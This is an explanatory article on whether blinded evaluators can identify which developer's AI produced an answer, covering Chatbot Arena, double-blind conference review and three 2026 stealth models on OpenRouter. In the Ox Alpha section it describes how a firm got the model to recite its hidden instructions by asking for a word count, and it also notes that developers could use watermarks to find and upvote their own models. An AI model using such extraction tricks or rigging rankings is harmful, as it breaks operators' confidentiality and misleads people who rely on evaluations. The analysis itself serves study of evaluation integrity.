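# Can blinded evaluators work out which company's AI they are judging?

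## What blinding is for and how it can fail

A visitor to the website Chatbot Arena types a request, say for a letter asking a landlord to mend the boiler. Two letters come back side by side, headed "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor reads both and votes for B as the better one. The site doesn't show which AI system wrote each letter until the visitor has voted.

Both letters came from language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users' messages. The company or research group that builds a model is its developer. OpenAI builds the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic builds Claude, and Google builds Gemini. Most large developers offer several models at once, so a person can work out which developer's model wrote a letter without knowing the exact model. Knowing the developer can be enough to bias someone with strong feelings about that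 company.

Blinding means not telling evaluators who or what produced the work they are judging. In a blind pairwise comparison, a person sees two unlabelled answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that set out the methods of the website of that name, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they used pairs because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one marking scheme. Almost anyone can say which of two draft letters they prefer.

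Blinded evaluations hide the names of the models because evaluators already have opinions about the companies that make them. They have read about the companies in the news, and they may subscribe to one company's product or have given up another's after a bad experience. If they knew which company's model wrote a response, their votes would reflect their opinion of the company as well as the response. Arena's *FAQ* gives fairness and the removal of potential bias as the reasons for anonymity. Hiding the names also makes cheating harder, because an employee who wants to raise their own company's model in the rankings has to identify it first.

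Medical researchers also use blinding. In a drug trial, it is meant to spread patients' expectations equally between the group that gets the drug and the group that gets the dummy pill (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023, *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*). An Arena voter is more like an outcome assessor, the person who scores how patients are doing. The review *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covered 52 trials from high-impact journals, and 44 of them reported using assessors who did not know which treatment a patient had received. Szigeti and colleagues add that expectations can have the most influence when the outcome is subjective, as with pain or mood. A voter's preference between two letters is also highly subjective.

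LMSYS, a research organisation, opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. Chatbot Arena has since become a company, formerly called LMArena and now called Arena. The first leaderboard, published a week after the launch, ranked nine models using about 4,700 votes (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023, *Chatbot Arena*). By 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

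Several rules protect the blinding. The leaderboard counts only votes cast while the models' names are hidden, so it ignores votes from users who chose two models by name to compare. Once a vote has revealed the names, the site draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Chiang and colleagues also describe a keyword filter that removes conversations containing the name of a model or a company.

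### How votes become ratings

The leaderboard gives each model a number, its rating. Ratings are tied to votes by a formula that chess players have long used:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and P is the probability that a voter prefers A's answer. Only the difference between the ratings matters. With equal ratings, the power of ten is 1 and the probability is one half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one (*Elo Uncovered*, 2023), or about 91%. The number 400 and the 1,000 points that Arena adds to every score are conventions that make the figures look like chess ratings.

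Turned round, the formula converts a win rate into a lead:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P))

At first the site adjusted ratings after each vote, using the Elo system from chess. The winner took points from the loser, and took more if the result was surprising. Ratings computed this way depend on the order of the votes, a weakness that *SciArena* (2025), a platform for judging answers to scientific questions, also notes. This dependence can be reasonable in chess, because players improve and their recent games are better evidence of their skill, but a fixed version of a language model does not improve.

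LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that in December 2023 the site kept its formula but began to fit all the ratings together, using the Bradley–Terry model. A computer searches for the ratings that would have made the full record of votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. In the basic version, the search ends when each model's actual number of wins equals the number the formula predicts, given the opponents it met.

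That calculation gives a vote for a favourite company the same weight as a vote for the better letter, because it doesn't include voters' reasons.

Small shifts matter because the scores at the top of the table are close. On 22 November 2026 the first model scored 1,527, the second 1,520 and the fifteenth 1,493. The 34-point gap between first and fifteenth implies that the first model would win about 55 of every 100 votes between them. Of the top fifteen models, eight came from Anthropic, four from Google and three from Meta.

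### Two conditions for harm

Blinding fails in a way that changes the result only if the evaluator forms a belief about the source and that belief changes the judgement. A voter who recognises which company's AI wrote letter B doesn't bias the result if they don't care who wrote it. Neither does a voter who loathes one of the companies but has no idea which letter, if either, came from its AI.

An evaluator's belief about which company made an AI can affect their vote even if the belief is wrong. A voter who mistakes the AI labelled B for Google's may still reward or punish it because they think it is Google's. It is therefore useful to distinguish identification, which means correctly working out the source, from believed identity, which is the source the evaluator has in mind, right or wrong, and which is what votes respond to.

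Szigeti and colleagues simulated drug trials with the same two links. The simulated patients guessed correctly 70% of the time whether they had received the real treatment, which improved scores by 3 points. When belief had no influence on the scores, the usual analysis estimated an effect of 3.02 points, even though the blinding was poor. When patients also reported feeling better because they believed they had the real treatment, the same analysis estimated 5.69 points.

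For votes on a pair of models, the two conditions fit into one line:

observed win rate = w + r × d

The first term, w, is the win rate model A would have under perfect blinding. The variable r is the share of votes cast with a belief about which model is which. The last term, d, is the average shift that belief causes in those votes, compared with how the same people would have voted without it. It is positive if the belief helps model A and negative if it hurts. If r or d is zero, the observed win rate equals w.

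Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models are equally good (w = 0.50), that three voters in ten have a view about who wrote the answers (r = 0.3), and that this view raises A's chance of winning their votes by 20 percentage points (d = 0.2). The observed win rate is then 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56, which the second formula converts to a lead of about 42 rating points for a model that is no better than its opponent. If the same thing happened against every opponent, the model's rating would be about 42 points too high, more than the distance from first place to fifteenth.

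Collecting more votes does not remove the 42 points in the illustration. It only narrows the margin around them, which makes the figure look well established. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). For two equal models compared 1,000 times, chance alone leaves a margin of roughly 22 points either way. After 10,000 comparisons, the margin is about 7 points.

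Very different groups of voters can also produce the same win rate. A person who sets out to promote a model will vote for it every time they recognize it, whatever it wrote. Against an equal opponent, this raises the model's chance of winning the vote by 0.5, the largest possible shift. If 12 votes in every 100 are cast this way, the model's win rate is 0.56, the same as with 30 mildly partial votes.

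### When opposite loyalties cancel

Because d is an average, it can be close to zero even when many people let the developer's name influence their votes. Suppose half of the 30% of voters in the illustration like A's developer and half dislike it, with shifts of +0.2 and −0.2. Then d is zero and the observed win rate is 0.50, as it should be. If two thirds like the developer and one third dislike it, d rises to about 0.07, the observed win rate to 0.52 and the false lead to 14 points.

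Poor guessing has a similar effect. Suppose all of these voters favour one company and know that it wrote one of the two answers, but aren't sure which. If they guess at random, they favour that company's answer only half the time, and between equal models the bias cancels out. If they guess correctly 70% of the time, d is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.08, which is worth about 17 points.

Relying on this would be a mistake, because the people best able to recognise a model are those who use it every day, and most of them presumably use it because they like it. Even if the model has as many detractors as admirers, fewer of the detractors will recognise it, so admirers would be over-represented among the votes counted in r.

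Opposing loyalties also cancel out fully only when the two models are about equally good. Suppose A is clearly better, with w = 0.70, and 30% of voters ignore the answers and vote on the name alone, half of them for A and half against. A wins 50% of those votes instead of the 70% it should have won, so d is −0.2. Its observed win rate drops to 0.64, and its lead shrinks by about a third, from 147 points to about 100, even though the loyalties are evenly balanced.

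Statisticians have studied the equivalent problem in drug trials. Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, in which patients who believed they had the treatment scored themselves 0.2 higher on average and those who believed they had the placebo scored themselves 0.2 lower. When guesses were evenly split in both groups, the errors cancelled. They also cancelled when most patients in both groups believed they had the treatment, because both groups then exaggerated alike. Similarly, a voter who thinks both letters came from one company has no reason to favour either because of the name. But when 60% of each group guessed correctly, 20% guessed wrongly and 20% had no opinion, the useless treatment appeared to raise scores by 0.16. That rose to 0.24 when believing in the treatment shifted scores twice as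 much as believing in the placebo. Bang thinks exact cancellation would be nearly impossible in practice.

A developer gains on a leaderboard if voters recognise its models more often than rival models, or like them better once they recognise them. A bonus that every developer received equally would mostly cancel out in comparisons between them.

### Four routes to a name

Blinding can fail in several ways. An evaluator can look up the source, for instance by searching online for the code name under which a company is testing an unreleased model. An evaluator or a piece of software can recognise a model's stylistic fingerprint, the regularities of wording, length and formatting that distinguish its text from other models' text. The model can name itself, either unprompted or because the user asked which company made it. A developer can also watermark its model's text, adding a statistical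 signal to the choice of words so that anyone with the key can identify it.

These routes are open to different people. Style can reveal a model's identity to a voter who isn't trying to learn it, and an answer can include the model's name even if the voter didn't ask. To look something up, a voter has to decide to do it and spend some time on it. Ordinary voters can't use a watermark because they don't have the key, but a developer could use one to find its own model among the anonymous answers and vote for it.

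## Conference reviewers who searched for the papers they were judging

Academic conferences offer some of the best evidence on how often evaluators look up a source that the organisers have hidden from them. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which send each submission to several other researchers for review. Many of these conferences use double-blind review, in which the organisers do not tell authors and reviewers each other's identity. Authors leave their names off the copy they submit, but many also post a preprint, a public copy that usually carries their names, before or during the review. In machine learning, most preprints go on the website arXiv. A reviewer who searches online for the title of an anonymous submission may find the authors' names within seconds.

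### A survey with one question

In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how many reviewers search for the papers they are judging. They worked with two double-blind conferences in 2021: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 5,361 submissions and 4,699 reviewers, and the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), which had 498 submissions and 190 reviewers.

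After the reviewers submitted their first reviews, the researchers emailed them a link to an anonymous survey with one yes-or-no question about the review period: "did you search for any of your assigned papers on the Internet?" A note told reviewers to answer yes only if they had been trying to find the paper itself, not if they came across it while looking for related work. Without that note the answers would have meant little, because looking for related work is a normal part of reviewing. The survey was anonymous because answering yes meant admitting to deliberately getting around the blinding. An outside voting service collected the answers and gave the researchers only the totals.

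At ICML, 269 of the 753 reviewers who answered (36%) said they had searched for a paper they were judging. At EC, 41 of 97 (42%) said the same. EC had so few respondents that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The survey's main weakness is its low response rate. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers and 51% of EC's answered. The true share of ICML reviewers who searched could be anywhere from 6%, if none of those who didn't answer had searched, to 90%, if all of them had. For EC, the range is 22% to 71%. The extremes are unlikely, but the true shares could still be far from a third.

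Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the true share of reviewers who searched is higher than they measured. Some may have been reluctant to admit searching, even anonymously, and others had no need to search because they had already seen the paper. The measured share could also be too high, because the invitation said the survey was about the consequences of posting preprints. It may have attracted people who follow preprints closely, and they may search more than other reviewers.

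An earlier survey, run in 2017 by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) among its community, produced a lower figure for a narrower question. ACL runs the main conferences on computer processing of language. *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing* (Foster, Hearst and colleagues, 2017) found that 108 of 472 people who had reviewed for ACL, or 23%, had at some time searched for a preprint after an organiser told them one existed.

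All of these figures count reviewers, and a reviewer handles several papers. In the ICML survey, a reviewer who looked up one paper out of five and found nothing counts as having searched, as does one who looked up all five and found every author. The researchers also didn't ask whether reviewers searched before or after forming an opinion of the paper.

### What a search could find

A search reveals the authors only if the paper is online under their names. At ICML, 1,934 of the 5,361 submissions (36%) were on arXiv before the end of the review process. At EC, the researchers searched for every submission by hand and found 183 of the 498 (37%) online.

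These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many ICML reviews searching could have unblinded. The study's figures imply that each reviewer had four or five papers on average. The estimate assumes that the respondents were typical and that a search succeeded whenever the paper was on arXiv. Searching would then have revealed the authors in about 3% of reviews if each reviewer who searched looked up one paper, and in 13% if they looked up all their papers. So even when a third of reviewers search, searching can leave most reviews blind.

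Other reviewers had come across the paper before they were given it, on arXiv, on social media or at a talk. Rastogi and colleagues asked ICML's reviewers about this on a compulsory form. For submissions on arXiv, 635 of 7,594 answers (8.4%) were "yes". The figure for EC was 20.5%, but there the researchers asked people about papers in their area that they were not reviewing, and only 56% replied. The researchers think EC's figure is higher because its research community is small and close-knit.

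Papers from prestigious institutions were slightly more visible. At ICML, reviewers had already seen 10.9% of the papers with an author from an institution in the top ten ranks, against 7.2% of the rest. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between an institution's rank and its papers' visibility was only 0.06 at ICML and 0.05 at EC, and the EC result could be due to chance. The researchers compared papers that had been online for similar lengths of time, but they could not account for every other difference. For example, leading institutions may work more on fashionable topics, so people might read their papers for the topic rather than the name.

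### Guessing without a search

A reviewer can often guess who wrote a paper from its subject or the earlier work it builds on. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* at three 2016 software conferences (ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI). They used a blinding check, in which evaluators guess the source after scoring the work. The review form asked whether reviewers thought they knew at least one author and, if so, who.

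Depending on the conference, reviewers did not guess at an author in 70% to 86% of reviews. When they did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Overall, 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess.

Correct guesses were more common when counted by paper than by review, because each paper had at least three reviewers and only one had to guess correctly. At least one reviewer correctly named an author for 25% of the papers at ASE, 44% at PLDI and 50% at OOPSLA.

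In 75 of their explanations, ASE's reviewers said they had guessed from the paper's topic. In another 31 they pointed to giveaways such as a reference to the authors' own earlier work or code, in 21 they said they had read or reviewed a previous draft, and in 3 they mentioned a talk. Reviewers who called themselves experts on the topic guessed more often than others but were not reliably more accurate. The conference organisers also heard more than once from committee members who had been certain a colleague had written a paper and had been wrong.

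These numbers also have limitations. The question was optional, so some reviewers who left it blank may have suspected who the authors were. Asking it may also have prompted some reviewers to wonder about the authors when they otherwise wouldn't have. The researchers had helped run the conferences, and they acknowledge that they all supported double-blind review.

They also compared the guesses with the conferences' decisions:

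| Conference | Papers accepted when nobody guessed | Papers accepted when someone guessed correctly | Papers accepted when every guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 21.2% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| OOPSLA | 20.7% | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| PLDI | 6.8% | 22.3% | 25.0% |

At PLDI, papers did far better when a reviewer guessed who wrote them, with no visible difference between right and wrong guesses. Reviewers' beliefs about who wrote a paper may have influenced their judgment of it. Le Goues and colleagues suggest the reverse, that reviewers who liked a paper were more willing to attribute it to a researcher they had heard of. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the pattern did not appear at ASE.

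### Whether knowing the authors changes the review

The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, tested whether seeing who wrote a paper changes a reviewer's judgement. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes how the organisers randomly split reviewers into two equal groups, only one of which could see authors' names and institutions. Each of the 500 papers went to reviewers from both groups, normally two from each.

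The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure a paper's quality. For papers with equal scores, they estimated how the authors' reputation affected reviewers who could see it. A famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) by 1.63, an author from a top university by 1.58, and an author from a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook) by 2.10. A 30% chance of a favourable recommendation would rise to about 41% with a famous author and 47% with an author from a top company.

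These estimates may be unreliable. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods. One problem is that quality was measured poorly. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average would have missed much of what makes one paper better than another. If famous authors do write better papers, some of that missed quality would show up in the results as an effect of fame.

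Another difficulty is that the two groups may have differed in how much they already liked the papers they got, because reviewers bid for the papers they wanted. Those who saw the authors' names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 in the blinded group, and favoured papers from top universities and companies.

Tomkins and colleagues also describe an experiment at an orthopaedics journal that avoids both problems, because every reviewer got the same paper. Okike and co-workers made up a submission, listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and collected 119 reviews. Reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable. The experiment used only one paper, with unusually eminent names, but the paper's quality is unlikely to explain the difference.

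At WSDM, everyone in one group saw the names. At a double-blind conference only some reviewers discover them, so the average effect on the scores is smaller. In the formula for votes, w + r × d, the WSDM experiment estimates d, and the ICML survey gives evidence about r. In the top-company example, seeing the name adds 17 percentage points to the chance of a favourable recommendation. If searching reveals the name in 3% to 13% of reviews, the average chance rises by between half a point and just over two points, which is a small change for most papers but could decide a borderline one.

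#### Did preprints help well-known authors?

To look for an effect, Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) compared papers that had a preprint during review with papers that did not. They used about 5,000 submissions to the 2019 and 2020 meetings of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which also publishes its reviews and decisions for rejected papers. Papers with a preprint had a higher acceptance rate than those without if their authors were among the most cited, and a lower one if their authors were among the least cited. The pattern in the scores was clearest when reviewers had rated their own expertise as low, perhaps because reviewers who were unsure of a paper relied more on the authors' names.

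The researchers stress that this is a correlation and make no causal claim. Well-known authors may put their strongest papers online early. Rastogi and colleagues raise the same objection, and their data from ICML do not fit the idea that preprints help prestigious institutions in particular. The correlation between an institution's rank and acceptance was 0.11 for online papers and 0.16 for the rest. If reviewers were finding prestigious names on arXiv and rewarding them, the correlation should have been stronger for the papers they could find.

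Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of early posting on acceptance from the effect of a paper's quality. They took 1,486 papers submitted to the 2018 to 2022 ICLR conferences that were on arXiv before the review deadline, and matched each with a similar paper that wasn't. They matched papers on 18 features, including topic, length, and the authors' citations and institutions. Before adjusting for quality, the acceptance rate was about 10 percentage points higher for the papers posted early. But those papers also drew more than twice as many citations over three years as their matches, so they were probably better or more appealing to begin with.

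Elazar and colleagues therefore used later citations as a stand-in for quality:

estimated effect = (gap in acceptance) − (gap in the share of papers that became highly cited)

Both gaps are between the early papers and their matches. The researchers assumed that quality widens both gaps while early posting affects only acceptance, so subtracting one gap from the other should leave the effect of posting. They ran nine versions, each with a different definition of "highly cited". The effect was below 4 points in seven of them, and in four it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no significant difference between well-known and lesser-known authors or institutions. If anything, before the allowance for quality, papers from the top ten institutions gained least.

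The weak point is the assumption that early posting doesn't itself bring citations. If it does, the subtraction removes too much and the true effect is larger. Nobody can check this with the existing data, and Elazar and colleagues call for a randomised trial.

#### Showing reviewers the names afterwards

The organisers of Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) 2023 hid the authors' names until a reviewer had submitted a review, then revealed them and let the reviewer change it. Shah found that 67% of committee members' reviews and 54% of outside experts' reviews came from people who said, when they submitted, that they had no idea who the authors were. The rest came from reviewers who knew (20% and 25%) or thought they had a reasonable guess (13% and 21%).

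Committee members could also see each other's reviews after submitting their own, so they might have changed their scores for other reasons. Shah therefore kept only the committee reviews that were the first for their paper, plus all the outside reviews. Reviewers changed the overall score in 32 (7.1%) of these 451 reviews once the authors' names were visible. The changes were not significantly related to the rank of the authors' institutions.

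Even 7.1% overstates the effect of the names. Reviewers who already knew who the authors were learned nothing from the reveal, but they still changed 6 of their 110 scores (5.5%). Reviewers who hadn't known changed 19 of 254 (7.5%). The difference is two percentage points, and with numbers this small it could be due to chance.

This is compatible with the WSDM result, because the reviewers saw the names at different stages. WSDM's reviewers saw them before choosing their papers, and could have read every page with the authors in mind. ITCS's reviewers had already written a judgement, and they knew that someone would analyse any changes they made. A name may matter less to a person who has already committed to a score. If so, it would matter whether reviewers search for a paper before they read it or after they have drafted the review.

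### What the conferences did about it

Conferences have disagreed about whether to restrict authors, reviewers or neither. ICML and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, let authors post preprints during review. CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, banned authors from advertising submissions on social media. ACL adopted stricter rules after a 2017 survey in which 88% of its 623 respondents called double-blind review important and 65% thought it more important than being able to post preprints.

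In 2018 ACL introduced an anonymity period, which ran from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. According to ACL's *Submission, Review and Citation Policy*, its conferences would reject a paper if the authors posted or updated a preprint with their names on it during that time. Authors could still submit a paper that had gone online earlier. ACL's *Reviewer Guidelines* told reviewers not to try to find out who the authors were.

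The exception for earlier preprints left a large gap, judging by data from ICML, which had no such rule. Of the 1,934 ICML submissions on arXiv, 1,016 had been posted more than a month before the deadline, and reviewers were about as likely to have seen these (8.6%) as those posted later (8.1%). A well-staffed laboratory could also get around the rule by finishing its paper a month early, as one graduate student told Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (*The Double Bind*, 2026).

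Researchers also had good reasons to want preprints. Peer review is slow, and in fields that rely on journals, such as economics, it can take years. A preprint lets other people use the work in the meantime and establishes who had the idea first. Junior researchers may need that most, since they have less of a reputation, and in ACL's 2017 survey graduate students made up two thirds of the people who always posted their papers. But some of them also have the most to gain from anonymity. An author from a little-known university has to choose between publicizing a paper and having it reviewed by people who don't know where it came from.

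ACL dropped the anonymity period on 12 January 2024. Submissions still have to be anonymous, but authors can post and discuss their papers under their own names at any time. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for most ACL conferences, said it would give priority to reviews by people who don't know who wrote the paper. ACL cautioned authors against publicising their work too widely, because ACL would still need qualified reviewers who hadn't heard of the work.

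Preprints then became much more common. Pranav and colleagues examined 46,923 papers from ACL's conferences and found that the share with a preprint available during review rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. In 2025, the share was 52% for papers from the 50 institutions that publish most in the field and 36% for papers from those ranked below 250th.

They also analysed 1,923 reviews in which reviewers said whether they knew who the authors were. For papers from the top 50 institutions, the average score on a five-point scale was 3.47 when the reviewer knew and 3.21 when they didn't. For other institutions, the differences were smaller (0.05 and 0.10 points) and not statistically significant. This is roughly the pattern you would expect if reviewers reward prestigious names, but it is weaker evidence than the WSDM experiment because reviewers weren't randomly assigned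 to know who the authors were, and they may be more likely to have heard of the better papers. The data also cover only accepted papers. Pranav and colleagues regard that as a way to hold quality roughly constant, but accepted papers still vary a great deal in quality.

Pranav and colleagues conclude that the anonymity period didn't protect researchers from less prominent institutions. They base this largely on a survey of 75 researchers and interviews with 14. In the survey, 76% agreed that preprints benefit authors at well-resourced institutions more than other authors, yet 47% thought posting preprints had no effect on the reviews of their own papers.

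Rastogi and colleagues make two proposals that would leave authors free to post their papers. One is for conferences to tell reviewers plainly whether they may search for a paper. Neither ICML nor EC had a clear policy on this in 2021, so many of the reviewers who said in the survey that they had searched were not breaking any stated rule. ACL Rolling Review's current policy comes close to this proposal. Reviewers are asked to read the paper and form an impression before searching for related work, and not to deliberately look for the submission. If they learn or can guess who the authors are, they must say so on the review form. The ITCS results give some support to reading before searching, though nobody has published a test of whether reviewers follow that order.

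The other proposal is to require a different title and a reworded abstract for the version under review. A reviewer who searched online for the title would then be less likely to find the preprint, and one who did find it might not be sure it was the same paper. Bharadhwaj and colleagues would go further and have arXiv accept anonymous preprints, which 55% of respondents to ACL's 2017 survey also supported. Neither change would stop a reviewer from identifying authors whose talk they had already heard or whose line of research they recognised. The changes also wouldn't defeat software that attributes papers to their likely authors, a threat that *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) discusses.

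## Unnamed models on public test: what an online search turned up

A reviewer can search for an anonymous paper by its title, and people trying out an unnamed AI model can sometimes search for its code name. Developers may anonymously offer a model to the public before its official launch, under a name such as Pony Alpha. The industry calls these stealth models. A search for the code name can turn up other people's theories about who built the model. In 2026, three stealth models attracted so many theories that it is possible to reconstruct what a search would have found before each developer came forward, and whether it was true.

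All three appeared on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to dozens of models through a single interface. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counted 20 stealth releases by nine developers in 2025 and 2026.

### Why developers leave their names off

In a March 2026 report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Reuters described stealth launches as a way for companies across the industry to get unbiased feedback. Chatbot Arena hides models' names for the same reason.

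Developers have other motives too. *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”* (Zhang Yaqi, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports two suggested by a technology executive who posts as lizikk_zhu. The executive's view is that a weak model does less damage to a company's reputation if nobody knows whose it is, and that free access brings in real work, which tests a system better than internal trials do. The developer may also get to keep what people type. Hunter Alpha's page on OpenRouter said that its provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* listing said the provider would keep them but not train on them.

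Hiding the developer's name doesn't remove every interest that might bias the feedback. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, tried Ox Alpha and called it "very impressive". He may well not have known who built it, but Zhang points out that Stripe was buying OpenRouter at the time.

An earlier unannounced model, "gpt2-chatbot", caused a similar stir when it appeared on Chatbot Arena itself in April 2024. In the magazine Futurism, Landymore reported the software developer Simon Willison's complaint that "the entire Internet is running non-scientific 'vibe checks' in parallel". Willison thought that if the release was a publicity stunt, it went against the site's neutrality. LMSYS, which then ran the site, confirmed that it had previously worked with several developers to add their new models. Chatbot Arena has continued to include private test versions.

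The three cases from 2026 ended as follows:

| Code name | Appeared | Developers people named beforehand | Actual model | Confirmed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic, Z.ai | Z.ai's GLM-5 | 5 days |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | DeepSeek | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro | 7 days |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | Z.ai, Microsoft, Google, Xiaomi, DeepSeek | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 days |

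Z.ai is a Chinese developer whose former name, Zhipu AI, still appears in much of the coverage. Its main series of language models is called GLM.

### Pony Alpha

The first guesses about Pony Alpha were wrong. According to *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, people wondered whether it was DeepSeek's next model, a new version of xAI's Grok or a variant of Anthropic's Claude. They then suspected Z.ai. Users found prompts that got the model to say it was GLM, and its style resembled that of Z.ai's earlier GLM models. Z.ai had also announced that GLM-5 would come out around the Lunar New Year. Some people noticed that the name "Pony" fit 2026, the Year of the Horse.

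On 11 February Z.ai released GLM-5 and confirmed that Pony Alpha had been part of it. Someone who searched on the first day could therefore have settled on any of three wrong names, but a search a few days later would probably have turned up the right one.

The clues look stronger in hindsight. The Hugging Face article appeared after Z.ai had confirmed the answer, when it was easy to pick out the clues that had mattered. The zodiac clue would have fitted any Chinese company. A model's statement about its own name is weaker evidence than it seems, since Xi notes that GLM models running on people's own computers have identified themselves as Claude.

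### Hunter Alpha and the DeepSeek rumour

A search for Hunter Alpha would have led only to DeepSeek, which did not make it. On 18 March, a week after the model appeared, TechCentral's *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) carried a news agency report that people suspected DeepSeek of quietly testing its next system. Developers had been waiting for that system, V4, since the year before, when DeepSeek's cheap models set off a worldwide fall in technology shares.

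The suspicion was reasonable. Hunter Alpha's page listed one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the ability to take in up to a million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) at once. Both figures matched what Chinese media expected of V4, which they thought could launch as early as April. In its answers to Reuters, the model described itself as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end date of its data, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave, but it refused to name its developer. The engineer Daniel Dewhurst told Reuters that a model's style of reasoning reflects its training and is hard to disguise (Jungco, 2026, *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*).

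Later on 18 March, Xiaomi, a maker of smartphones and electric cars, said that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its model MiMo-V2-Pro.

Each clue fit DeepSeek, but none ruled out other developers. By August, for example, 48 of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue had a limit of exactly 1,048,576 tokens, the figure on Hunter Alpha's page. Companies that train models at about the same time can easily stop collecting data in the same month. Models' answers about themselves can also be wrong. Xi found that GLM-5.3-Flash gave its limit as 128,000 tokens when the official figure was 1,310,720.

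Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's AI team, used to work at DeepSeek and helped build its R1 model. Perhaps Luo brought methods that made the two companies' models reason in a similar style, though nobody has shown this. If so, people noticed a real likeness to DeepSeek but drew the wrong conclusion about who had built the model.

A careful searcher could have found doubts from Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models. He thought the speculation was understandable but said that Hunter Alpha's architecture didn't fully match that of DeepSeek's known models. To benefit, the searcher would have had to trust one tester over almost everyone else.

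### Ox Alpha and its token counts

Ox Alpha became available on 20 August 2026 as a free programming model that also accepted images and video. OpenCode, a programming tool that offered it too, said the model's provider could process 100 trillion tokens a day.

Xi reports that users asked the model about 300 times who had built it and never got a credible answer. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, by the marketing firm DEJAN, explains why. The firm asked the model how many words were in the previous message, which was the model's hidden instructions, and the model recited them as it counted. The instructions were to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. After the launch, Xi asked the public version the same questions, and it answered that it was Z.ai's GLM.

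People therefore looked for evidence that instructions to the model couldn't suppress. The most useful evidence came from its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. One tokenizer might keep "landlord" whole while another splits it into "land" and "lord", so the same text can produce different token counts with different models. Services like OpenRouter report the number of tokens with each reply because customers normally pay by the token, so a programmer can send the same text to two models and compare the counts.

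Two models with the same tokenizer usually won't report the same count, because the count includes any hidden instructions that the provider adds to the user's text:

reported count = tokens in hidden instructions + tokens in user's text

With a shared tokenizer, the second term is the same for both models. Subtracting one count from the other leaves only the difference between the two sets of hidden instructions, which stays the same whatever the user sends. The test is therefore to send several texts and see whether the gap between the counts ever changes. On 23 August, three days before the reveal, Xi found a constant gap of 75 tokens between Ox Alpha and two GLM models, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2. On 27 August Xi repeated the comparison with the newly released GLM-5.3-Flash, using Ox Alpha's earlier counts:

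| Text sent | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long text in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long text in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The instructions that DEJAN recovered may explain the gap. They are 56 words long, which with punctuation could plausibly come to about 75 tokens.

The choice of texts matters because two different tokenizers have few chances to split a short sentence differently. On three short prompts, the gap between Ox Alpha and each of three unrelated models (Step-3.7-Flash, Hy3 and Kimi K3) also stayed the same or nearly the same. Step-3.7-Flash had the same 75-token gap as the GLM models, but across 20 prompts, including long ones, its gap ranged from 69 to 77. Someone using only the short prompts would have accepted five models as matches, three of them wrongly.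 On the full set, only the two GLM models still matched.

#### Why a match is not proof

A perfect match shows only that two models probably use the same tokenizer, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 matched equally well. The unnamed model was a third model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai had built on a new architecture and hadn't yet released.

A shared tokenizer also does not prove that one company built both models. Z.ai publishes many of its models for others to download, so another developer could build on one of them and keep the tokenizer. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) quotes a warning from the programmer unclecode, who wrote a tool for comparing anonymous models, that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity".

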